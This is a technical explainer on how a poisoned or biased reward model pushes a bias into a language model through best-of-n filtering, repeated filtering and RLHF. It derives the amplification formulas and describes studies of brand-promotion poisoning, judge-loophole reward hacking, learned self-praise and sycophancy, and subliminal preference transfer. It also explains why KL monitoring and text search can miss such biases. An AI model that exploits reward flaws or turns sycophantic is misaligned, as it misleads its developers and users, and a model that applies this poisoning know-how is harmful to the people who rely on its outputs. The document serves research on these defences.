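Even without an attacker, a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect predictor of its effect in training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of randomly flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the standard of true quality and the others as imperfect proxies. They then compared each proxy's accuracy with how much a policy trained with it improved by that standard.

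The rank correlation was 0.75 when best-of-n selection produced the responses and 0.61 when PPO did, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though many people would call those figures moderate. More important for choosing a reward model, they found that models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Random label flips are also fairly easy for an accuracy test to detect because they cause errors across the whole dataset, while a narrow poisoned bias causes almost no errors that the test can detect.

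One reason accuracy is only loosely connected to training results is that it measures only which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores for different responses were very close together. It improved the policy more slowly than several less accurate models did. Accuracy still matters, because over longer training, inaccurate reward models are more likely to push the policy in the wrong direction. For best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

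Differences in benchmark scores can also matter less than whether the reward model suits the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies under PPO. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed, and a top benchmark score often didn't prevent this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes revised measures that give more weight to errors that would harm training. These usually predict the policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

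A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which responses are used in the test. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models had 76% accuracy on responses from other language models but only 59% on responses from the policy it was about to train. Even a test on the policy's own responses can go out of date. In a small simulation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model was accurate on the initial policy's outputs, but its accuracy fell quickly as training changed the policy. True reward rose at first and then began to decline.

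## How filtering writes the bias into training data

Filtering is often the first stage at which a biased reward model affects the policy. An accuracy test compares two responses at a time, while a filter may compare 32 and keep only the highest-scoring one. As a result, a rare feature that the reward model overrates can end up in a large share of the training set.

### The best of 32

In best-of-n selection, developers keep only the highest-scoring of n responses to each prompt. Suppose that 2% of the policy's responses mention a certain brand, whatever the prompt, and that the reward model's bonus for the brand is large enough to outweigh every other difference between responses. The winning response then mentions the brand unless none of the n responses do. If p is the probability that a response mentions the brand, each response lacks it with probability 1 − p, and all n lack it with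 probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The share of kept responses that mention the brand is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.02 and n = 32, this is 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.476. Filtering raises mentions from one response in 50 to nearly one in two before any reinforcement learning.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives a general formula for the probability that best-of-n selection returns a given response. Summing this probability over all responses that mention the brand gives the same result.

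The share rises with the number of samples, n. With the same 2% starting rate, it is 7.8% for n = 4, 18.3% for n = 10 and 86.7% for n = 100. When p is very small, the share is close to n times p, so selection can make a rare feature at most n times as common. Selection can't introduce a feature that the policy never produces.

Beirami and colleagues also prove a limit on how far best-of-n selection can move a policy's outputs from its original distribution. They measure this shift with KL divergence, which is also the quantity used in the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. For n = 32, the divergence is at most about 2.5, regardless of which outputs the reward model scores highly. A small divergence is therefore not evidence that the reward model selected for the right qualities.

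### What a smaller bonus does

The 47.6% figure is an upper bound. With a smaller bonus, a very good response without the brand can still beat a mediocre one with it. How often this happens depends on the size of the bonus relative to the spread of the rest of the score. The next table assumes that the rest of the score follows a bell curve among responses to the same prompt, and that responses with and without the brand are equally good on average.

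| Bonus, in standard deviations of the rest of the score | Share of kept responses with the brand (p = 2%, n = 32) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 40% |
| Large enough to outweigh everything | 47.6% |

Even a bonus of half a standard deviation more than doubles the share. But the share gets near the upper bound only when the bonus is large, because the response must outscore 31 others. With a bonus of one standard deviation, a response that mentions the brand outscores a single plain response 76% of the time, but outscores all of 31 plain responses only about 17% of the time.

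If responses that mention the brand are worse on average, their lower quality offsets some of the bonus. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. Keeping the top-scoring response makes a trait more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to have it, with a larger increase as the number of samples grows, and less common if they are less likely to have it. A developer who knows which trait to look for can check which case applies by scoring a batch of responses and measuring how the trait's frequency changes with the score.

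The upper bound also assumes that the brand is equally likely to appear in responses to every prompt. Suppose instead that it appears in 20% of responses to a tenth of the prompts and never in responses to the rest. The average is still 2%, but selection can raise it only to about 10%, because the other 90% of prompts have no responses that mention the brand.

Selecting the highest-scoring responses across all prompts can have a larger effect than selecting the best response to each prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 32 responses to each, about 640 of the 32,000 responses mention the brand. Selecting by prompt keeps about 476 of them, because some prompts have several responses that mention the brand and only one is kept. Selecting the top 1,000 responses overall keeps all 640 if the bonus still outweighs everything else.

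Zhang and colleagues planted preferences for bold text and lists in reward models, then tested best-of-n selection without retraining. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model with both preferences. As the number of samples grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

These increases are far below the upper bound. If every prompt were equally likely to produce bold text, an overwhelming bonus would have raised bold text's share to 67.3% with only two samples per prompt. The increases were smaller probably because the bonus was moderate and some prompts are much more likely than others to produce formatted responses. The poisoning doesn't account for the whole increase, because the reward model trained without the added biased pairs also favoured both formats, though generally less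 strongly.

### Why the bias outlasts the filter

The training set doesn't record why each response was selected, so supervised fine-tuning treats a response selected for its quality the same as one selected because of the bonus. If the policy imitates its training data perfectly, 47.6% of its new responses will mention the brand. At that point the policy produces the bias from a single sample, without the reward model.

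Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, deliberately use this kind of transfer. They wanted to combine two versions of a model and keep the reward high without running reinforcement learning again. They generated responses from a policy already trained for high reward and chose the combination that made those responses most probable. They reasoned that these responses should have a high reward, and that a model fitted to them should too. The same reasoning applies when some of the reward comes from a bonus for a brand.

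Replacing the reward model afterwards doesn't change the saved examples. Developers may reuse them in later rounds or train smaller models on them, as Meta did with Llama 2-Chat. A smaller model can learn a feature this way even if it would never have produced it itself, because p must be above zero only for the model that writes the responses.

Training a new model on another model's output doesn't always copy its bias. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) finds that text generated by a poisoned model rarely contains the poison, because ordinary prompts seldom fall in the small range that the poison affects. Raising the share of poisoned data in the first model's training to as much as 40% doesn't help the attacker, who doesn't control which prompts developers use to generate the text. This should protect later models fairly well against a bias with a secret trigger, but much less against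 a bias that can appear in an answer to any prompt.

### Repeating the selection

Developers often run several rounds of filtering. Lin and colleagues sample from the current model, fine-tune it on the highest-scoring samples, and then sample from the fine-tuned model, because they find this far more efficient than always sampling from the original model.

Repeating the filtering makes selection much stronger. Suppose a share F of the original policy's responses score at or below some level. The best of n responses falls at or below that level with probability Fⁿ. If the new policy imitates the winners perfectly, Fⁿ becomes the share of its responses at or below that level, and a second round reduces the share to (Fⁿ)ⁿ, or F to the power n². Two rounds with 32 samples each are therefore equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 responses from the original policy, and three rounds to choosing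 the best of 32,768.

With an overwhelming bonus and a 2% starting rate, nearly every response mentions the brand after two rounds. With a bonus of one standard deviation, the share rises to about 10%, then 27%, then 48%. Real fine-tuning copies its data imperfectly, so these figures only illustrate the process.

The bias also compounds under a gentler selection rule. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study users who choose among a model's outputs with probabilities that rise exponentially with the outputs' scores. With very many candidates, each round multiplies a response's probability by e raised to its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a reward model chose this way, a bonus of 1 on its scale for mentioning a brand would multiply the odds of a mention by about 2.7 each round. If 2% of responses mentioned the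 brand at first, the share would rise to 5%, then 13%, then 29%.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when a model retrains only on outputs selected in this way, it converges to the outputs with the highest reward. This optimizes human preferences only if the reward reflects them. Wei and Zhang found that when some of the users selecting outputs are malicious and their preferences conflict with genuine ones, mixing in real data isn't an adequate defence.

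### Three rounds with a poisoned reward model

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran the whole loop in *Best-of-Venom*, the brand promotion study introduced earlier, using two public preference datasets. They used about 44,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, which records people's choices between chatbot replies, and about 349,000 pairs from SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. They added poisoned pairs equal to 4.6% of the first dataset and 1% of the second.

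An older Google model, PaLM 2, wrote the poisoned replies by reworking good ones to mention the target. In one example, advice on preventing wrinkles goes on to praise Coca Cola for preventing thirst. The six targets were Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. The team tried a favourable and an unfavourable version for each target on each dataset, making 24 attacks.

The reward model and the policy were FLAN-T5 models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, respectively. The researchers first fine-tuned the policy on the preferred replies in the dataset, including the poisoned ones. They then ran three rounds of best-of-n selection and fine-tuning, using the poisoned reward model to select from 32 replies per prompt.

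As mentioned earlier, the poisoning barely affected clean accuracy, which averaged 71.8% on HH-RLHF and 72.7% on SHP.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if mentions of the target in the wanted tone trended upward and reached at least 10% of test prompts after three rounds. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve favourable attacks, the policy mentioned the target on at least 95% of test prompts, regardless of relevance. Unfavourable attacks were weaker, and the most successful one reached 75.2%.

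The table lists seven of the attacks. The third column shows how often the reward model scored a poisoned reply above the reply people had preferred. The remaining columns show the percentage of test prompts on which the top-ranked reply mentioned the target in the intended tone.

| Dataset | Target and tone | Reward model prefers poisoned reply | Before selection | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
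| HH-RLHF | Refugees, favourable | 95.4 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Antifa, unfavourable | 82.8 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 55.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Coca Cola, unfavourable | 71.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Pfizer, unfavourable | 77.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SHP | Pfizer, favourable | 94.6 | 29.8 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| SHP | Coca Cola, favourable | 94.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
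| SHP | Shell, unfavourable | 91.6 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The first two rows show the compounding clearly. However, the figures before selection can't safely be used as p in the formula above, because Baumgärtner and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of top-ranked replies, not of all samples.

The bias also spread beyond the chosen targets. When the researchers replaced each target with something similar, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, the poisoned reward models still scored the altered reply above the originally preferred one 63.8% of the time on HH-RLHF and 75.4% on SHP. For the real targets, the rates were 87.8% and 89.8%. A filter with this bias could also let in extra replies that promote a competitor.

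### When the attack worked

Baumgärtner and colleagues identified two thresholds, the first of which concerns the reward model. With one exception, every successful attack used a reward model that preferred the poisoned reply at least 82.8% of the time. The exception was the unfavourable Coca Cola attack on HH-RLHF, which reached 11.2% of prompts with a reward model that preferred the poisoned reply only 71.4% of the time. That attack's success rate was still rising in the third round, and the researchers suggest that attacks using other weakly poisoned reward models might also succeed given more rounds.

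The first threshold is understandably well above 50%, because a reply has to beat 31 others to enter the training data. But three of the six failed attacks, all on SHP, had reward models that passed this threshold, preferring the poisoned reply between 87% and 94% of the time.

The second threshold is how often the policy mentioned the target in the wanted tone before selection began. Every attack succeeded when this rate was above 5.3% of samples, but six also succeeded from lower rates. Both thresholds were identified after the fact from 24 attacks on one policy, so they may well differ for other models.

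The starting rate of favourable mentions and the reward model's preference for poisoned replies are not enough to predict whether an attack succeeds. Favourable mentions of refugees on HH-RLHF and of Coca Cola on SHP began at almost the same rate, and the two reward models preferred poisoned replies about equally often. Yet mentions of refugees spread to nearly every answer, while mentions of Coca Cola barely increased. This may be because the preference rates come from comparisons with replies written by PaLM 2. They don't measure how well the policy's own mentions of the target scored, or by how much those mentions beat the other 31 samples.

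### Giving the same samples to a clean reward model

To see how much the poisoned reward model mattered, the researchers also had a clean reward model choose from the poisoned policy's samples. After the initial fine-tuning and after the first round, the clean model picked few replies that mentioned the target, even though such replies were available and the poisoned model preferred them. It picked them often only once they made up a majority of the samples.

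A reward model with no bonus for the target would behave much the same way. It would select samples that mention the target roughly as often as they occurred, so it couldn't increase mentions much, or avoid them once nearly every sample contained one. A clean filter is therefore most useful early on. Baumgärtner and colleagues see this as a reason to draw the reward model's data and the fine-tuning data from different sources.

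The test is limited because the researchers only checked which samples from the fully poisoned loop the clean reward model would have picked. They never fine-tuned the policy on those picks. If a clean reward model had done the filtering from the start, mentions might never have become a majority.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the poisoned reward model, because the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. Replies promoting or attacking the target made up 2.3% of the fine-tuning examples for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP, so the policy had already learned to mention the target sometimes before any filtering. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would need a target that the clean policy already mentions fairly often, but they didn't test this.

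Africa and Mani found another reason not to assume that selection causes every change. They gave models various faults and then trained them with seven methods that use a model's own outputs or internal activity. Some of these methods select among several responses. Sycophancy usually increased, while reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) usually decreased. Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs without any selection produced much of that decrease. A fair test of a poisoned filter would therefore need a comparison policy fine-tuned on randomly chosen samples.

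The formula suggests that poisoning only the reward model would at first do little to promote a brand the policy almost never mentions. If one response in 10,000 contains the brand, even an overwhelming bonus raises its share of the kept responses to only 0.3% in the first round with 32 samples. Bold text and lists don't face this limit, because both were already in roughly half of the responses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment before any selection.

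## How reinforcement learning strengthens the bias

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores at every step, whereas a filter uses them once, to decide which responses to keep. If the scores include a bonus for mentioning a brand, reinforcement learning rewards the policy for mentioning it more often throughout training. The KL penalty limits this increase, and a short calculation shows by how much.

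### The best policy under a KL penalty

In the standard setup, training tries to maximise the average score minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the size of the charge. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit into one sum:

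$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Writing the objective in terms of this new distribution gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

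The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory work from 2005 and 2007, which language-model researchers later largely rediscovered.

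### What a bonus does to the odds

Suppose the score is q + bz + ε, as before, where z is 1 if the response mentions the brand. The exponential then splits into a product, and every response with the brand gets an extra factor of exp(b/β). If mentioning the brand is independent of everything else that affects the score, the other factors cancel when we compare responses with and without it:

$$\frac{P^*(z=1)}{P^*(z=0)} = e^{b/\beta} \times \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(z=1)}{P_{\text{ref}}(z=0)}$$

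With b = 1 and β = 0.5, the odds of a mention are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. If 2% of the reference model's responses mention the brand, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.151, which is a share of 13.1%. Smaller penalties have much larger effects:

| KL penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the brand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13.1% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 52.7% |
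| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.8% |

Best-of-n selection can make a feature at most n times as common, but this formula has no such limit. As β shrinks, the feature's share approaches 100% from any starting rate above zero. In best-of-n selection, the effect of a bonus also depends on how much the samples differ in other qualities, while here only the bonus's size relative to β matters.

The KL penalty does not distinguish between reward from the bonus and reward for quality, so raising β to limit the brand's rate also limits everything the developers wanted the policy to learn. Monitoring KL divergence would not reveal much either, because an increase in the brand's rate from 2% to 13.1% adds only about 0.14 to it. Best-of-32 selection, by comparison, can produce a divergence of about 2.5.

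If mentioning the brand lowers a response's quality by d, the factor becomes exp((b − d)/β). In the first section's example, the response with the brand was 0.5 points worse and had a bonus of 1. At β = 0.5, its odds would still rise by a factor of 2.7.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general case. A feature becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among responses that have it than among responses that don't. With a strong penalty (large β), this amounts to comparing average scores, but with a weak one the highest scores dominate and the direction can flip. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for responses with the feature and 0.8 for the rest, and responses with the feature score 0.2 points lower on average. At β = 2, the odds of the feature fall by about 5%. At β =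 0.5, they rise by about 38%, because the best responses with the feature outscore nearly everything else. Comparing average scores can therefore miss a bias that appears only under stronger optimization.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models give sycophantic responses higher scores, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its supervised counterpart, though the researchers didn't test the formula's exact predictions for reinforcement learning.

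### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may never reach. A neural network can represent only some policies, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that maximising the same objective over a limited set of policies means finding the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*. Training also usually stops after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, when the policy may have moved only part of the way towards π*.

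More importantly, the formula doesn't account for the fact that a policy can learn only from responses it generates. Suppose one response in a million has a feature with a bonus of 1. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts that the feature will reach 2.2% of responses. But a run of 300 steps with 256 responses each produces only 76,800 responses, so the feature would probably never appear or be rewarded. The same limit probably contributed to the 5% threshold in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

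Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how much sampling matters in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on maths problems, using an LLM judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges accepted empty answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They added 14 such patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data at different rates. Before training, they calculated the expected number of undeserved rewards per step by multiplying how often the policy produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it.

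In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one pattern. The first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest expected number of rewards. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12 runs. Doubling the expected number of rewards roughly halved the time until exploitation began. In control runs without the added patterns, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps, even though the judges had the same flaws.

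The noise term ε affects learning differently from a bonus. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty scoring, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can make learning stall or collapse. In one study it cites, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions reached 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% without errors. In another, a scorer that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python" reduced the success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%.

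GRPO also changes the formula. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight responses differ only in whether they mention the brand, this division makes a bonus of 0.5 and a bonus of 1 produce the same update. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the policy GRPO settles on doesn't follow the exponential formula, because of this division and because GRPO's penalty acts differently from the standard KL penalty. Higher-scoring responses still become more likely, but not necessarily by the factor of 7.4.

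### Eight biases in a controlled experiment

Wang and colleagues studied the effect of a known bonus in their testbed, CHERRL, using Qwen3.5-27B as both the ordinary judge and the second judge that detects the rewarded feature. The bonus in the main runs was 0.5, which is large because the ordinary score runs from 0 to 1.

The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. On each, it tested four biases separately:

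- particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench
- a warm or polite tone
- praise of the response itself
- a rigid three-part format

The researchers recorded the quality score separately from the total score, so they could see when the two began to diverge. They judged that exploitation began at the first step where the average bonus was substantial and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. Because any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cut-offs and reported the most frequent result.

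The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range across cut-offs | Odds ratio with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
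| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. That explanation would fit Lyu and colleagues' results.

The last column compares the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy finds a bias sooner when the feature co-occurs with success, because training then reinforces the feature along with good answers. The pattern is clear, but the three earliest biases had ratios close to 1, so they had little connection with success. The clearest contrast is self-praise, which tended to accompany poor answers and which the policy took more than 450 steps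 to find.

Six settings are too few to separate this explanation from others. A feature that is common at the start gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature was. On VerInstruct, for instance, the rewarded words appeared occasionally before the policy began to exploit them.

Exploitation also began earlier with a larger bonus. For the rewarded words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. For the format on VerInstruct, it began at steps 316, 301 and 262, respectively.

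### Patterns that are hard to write

Once exploitation began, most of the features spread quickly. On HealthBench, with a bonus of 0.5, the share of high-scoring responses containing the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the format was harder for a small model to write. To check, they prompted Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the requested words every time, the tone in 98.7% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the format spread.

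This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one slow case. The size of the bonus may also have mattered more for the easier features. The words on HealthBench took 29 steps to go from 20% to 60% with a bonus of 0.3, compared with 18 and 20 steps with the larger bonuses. A stronger policy might write rigid formats easily, and their difficulty would then no longer slow the bias.

### What the policies lost

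Wang and colleagues then tested the trained policies on benchmarks for the skills they were meant to learn. The dashes mark the two settings where the policy did not exploit the bias.

| Training | Instruction following (IFBench), after VerInstruct | Medical answers (HealthBench), after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
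| Bonus for format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for tone | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On instruction following, all three biased policies ended up worse than the model before training. On medical answers, the bonuses for words and tone erased most of the gain from training, while the bonus for self-praise left the policy 6.7 points below where it started. The self-praise bias took the longest to appear but did the most damage on both datasets, so a developer who checked only the first 400 steps would have missed the worst cases.

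The damage didn't show on every test. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained with the ordinary judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's grader may also have given higher scores to what the policy had learned to write.

### A preference that leaves no words behind

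These biases were all visible in the policy's responses. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference through responses that never mentioned the subject of that preference. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits by imitating apparently meaningless text that the other model wrote, an effect called subliminal learning.

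*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a judge can pass on a preference without writing the training text. In the experiment, a neutral model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge told to love a particular animal chose the better lists. Training the neutral model on those choices shifted its preference toward that animal, although the size of the effect varied between animals. The researchers isolated the judge's preference by comparing its scores with those of a neutral version when selecting lists, a step that ordinary training pipelines don't include.

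Kim and Choi removed that step and used GRPO. Their policies were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. In the main experiment, each policy's judge was the original version of the same model, made to favour an animal by a prompt or by fine-tuning. The policy wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, and the judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The policy received only this score from the judge. Lists containing the animals' names received the lowest reward in their group.

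Training changes a policy in many ways unrelated to animals. To isolate the effect of the judge's preference, the researchers trained each policy twice from the same starting point, for example once with a judge that favoured otters and once with a judge that favoured beavers. They then compared the probabilities that the two resulting policies assigned to each animal's name in answers to questions about their favourite animal.

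The researchers tried 48 combinations of policy, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the starting policy couldn't write enough valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the policy's preference moved measurably toward the judge's. Six of those 17 used lists of only numbers. To confirm the cause, the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, in two settings. The policies still changed just as much overall, but their preferences no longer moved toward the judge's.

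The effects were small. In the 17 settings, the relative probability of the two names differed between the paired policies by about 2% to 18%. The researchers sampled answers in 12 of the settings, and the animals that the policies named changed in only two. The evidence for those changes is weak after allowing for the number of tests.

The transfer also seems to depend on a close match between the judge and the policy. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting when the judge was built on the other model family. They also detected none with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, even those from the policy's own family. These judges' scores reflected their favourite animals, but they gave higher scores to different lists, which didn't push the policy in the same direction. The experiments could still have missed a small effect.

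"Preference" may be too strong a word for some of what the judges passed on. They favoured invented words that shared letters with the name of the animal in their prompt, and the animal also changed which sizes of number they favoured. Telling a judge that it hated the animal left most of its number preferences intact, so much of the signal came simply from the animal's name being in the prompt. But judges told to like rude or harsh answers also shifted how the Qwen policy described its own manner, by up to about one percentage point in its implied choices. In some other settings, the policy moved away from the judge's disposition.

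### What a text search can find

Text search worked well when OpenAI investigated ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these were about 78 times as frequent in "Nerdy" responses as in others. After tracing the mentions to the reward, OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with these words out of its training data.

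That worked because the rewarded feature was a word. A search for "otter" in Kim and Choi's training text would find nothing, since the rules excluded the animals' names. Someone who already suspected the judge might look for unusual letter patterns or number sizes, but nothing in the text would suggest an animal. Deleting every suspicious response would also leave the same judge scoring the next batch.

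It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary pipelines. Kim and Choi's judges scored text by its probability, which is a much finer signal than a rubric mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. Most reward models don't score text this way. The risk seems highest when a model learns from a copy of itself, as in Park and colleagues' pipeline, described earlier, although the judge there gave yes-or-no verdicts.

Kim and Choi suggest examining the judge before training instead. Developers would have the starting policy write a batch of responses, have the judge score them under a disposition and then under its opposite, and see whether the scores change in a way that would move the policy. In their tests with dispositions such as rudeness, this check identified the settings where no transfer occurred and the direction the others first moved in. It didn't always predict the final direction, because two settings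 reversed during training. It also works only for dispositions developers think to name.

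## What happens when the filter and the reward are the same model

When one reward model both filters the training data and supplies the reward, it amplifies any feature it scores too highly in two ways. The filter keeps too many examples with that feature, and reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for producing it. The combined effect can be much larger than either effect alone, depending on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference.

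### From 2% to 87%

Suppose, as before, that 2% of the original policy's responses mention a brand. The filter keeps the best of 32 responses, and reinforcement learning uses a bonus of 1 and a KL penalty of β = 0.5. In the simplest case, the responses are equally good apart from the brand, so the filter keeps one that mentions it whenever any of the 32 does. Filtering alone then raises the share of mentions to 47.6%, and reinforcement learning alone to 13.1%.

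Now suppose the policy learns to imitate the filtered responses perfectly, and this filtered policy becomes both the starting point and the reference for reinforcement learning. The second stage multiplies the odds that the first stage produced:

$$\frac{0.476}{0.524} \times e^{1/0.5} \approx 0.909 \times 7.39 \approx 6.72$$

Odds of 6.72 correspond to a share of 87.0%.

Real responses also differ in quality, which makes the combined effect smaller. A response without the brand passes a biased filter only if it is unusually good, and reinforcement learning rewards that quality too. The next table keeps the bonus and the KL penalty fixed but varies the spread of the rest of the score, which again follows a bell curve. The last column shows the result when reinforcement learning instead uses a clean reward model, which scores everything except the brand the same way as the poisoned one.

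| Bonus, in standard deviations of the rest of the score | After filtering | Then reinforcement learning with the same reward model | Then reinforcement learning with a clean reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| 2 | 26% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 64% | 19% |
| No other differences | 47.6% | 87.0% | 47.6% |

Reinforcement learning without the filter gives a final share of 13.1% in every row, so adding the filter raises the share only to 20% when the bonus is one standard deviation.

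The clean reward model gives no bonus for the brand, and in the first three rows it also reverses much of the filter's effect on the share of responses with the brand. This happens because the plain responses that survived the filter are better on average than the branded ones. In the last row, the responses don't differ in quality, so the share doesn't change after filtering.

### Which model the penalty refers to

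All these combined figures assume that the KL reference is the filtered model. If the reference is the original model, the best policy mentions the brand 13.1% of the time, whatever model reinforcement learning starts from, because the formula for the best policy contains only the reference and the reward. A policy that started at 47.6% would therefore mention the brand less often after a long enough run.

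In that case, filtering can affect the final policy only because real training stops before it reaches the optimum. The effect could still be large, since a policy that starts at 47.6% may not have moved far after a few hundred steps. Filtering also helps the policy discover the bonus. If one response in 10,000 mentions the brand, a run that generates 76,800 responses would produce only about 8 mentions at that starting rate. After best-of-32 filtering with an overwhelming bonus, the new starting rate would produce about 245.

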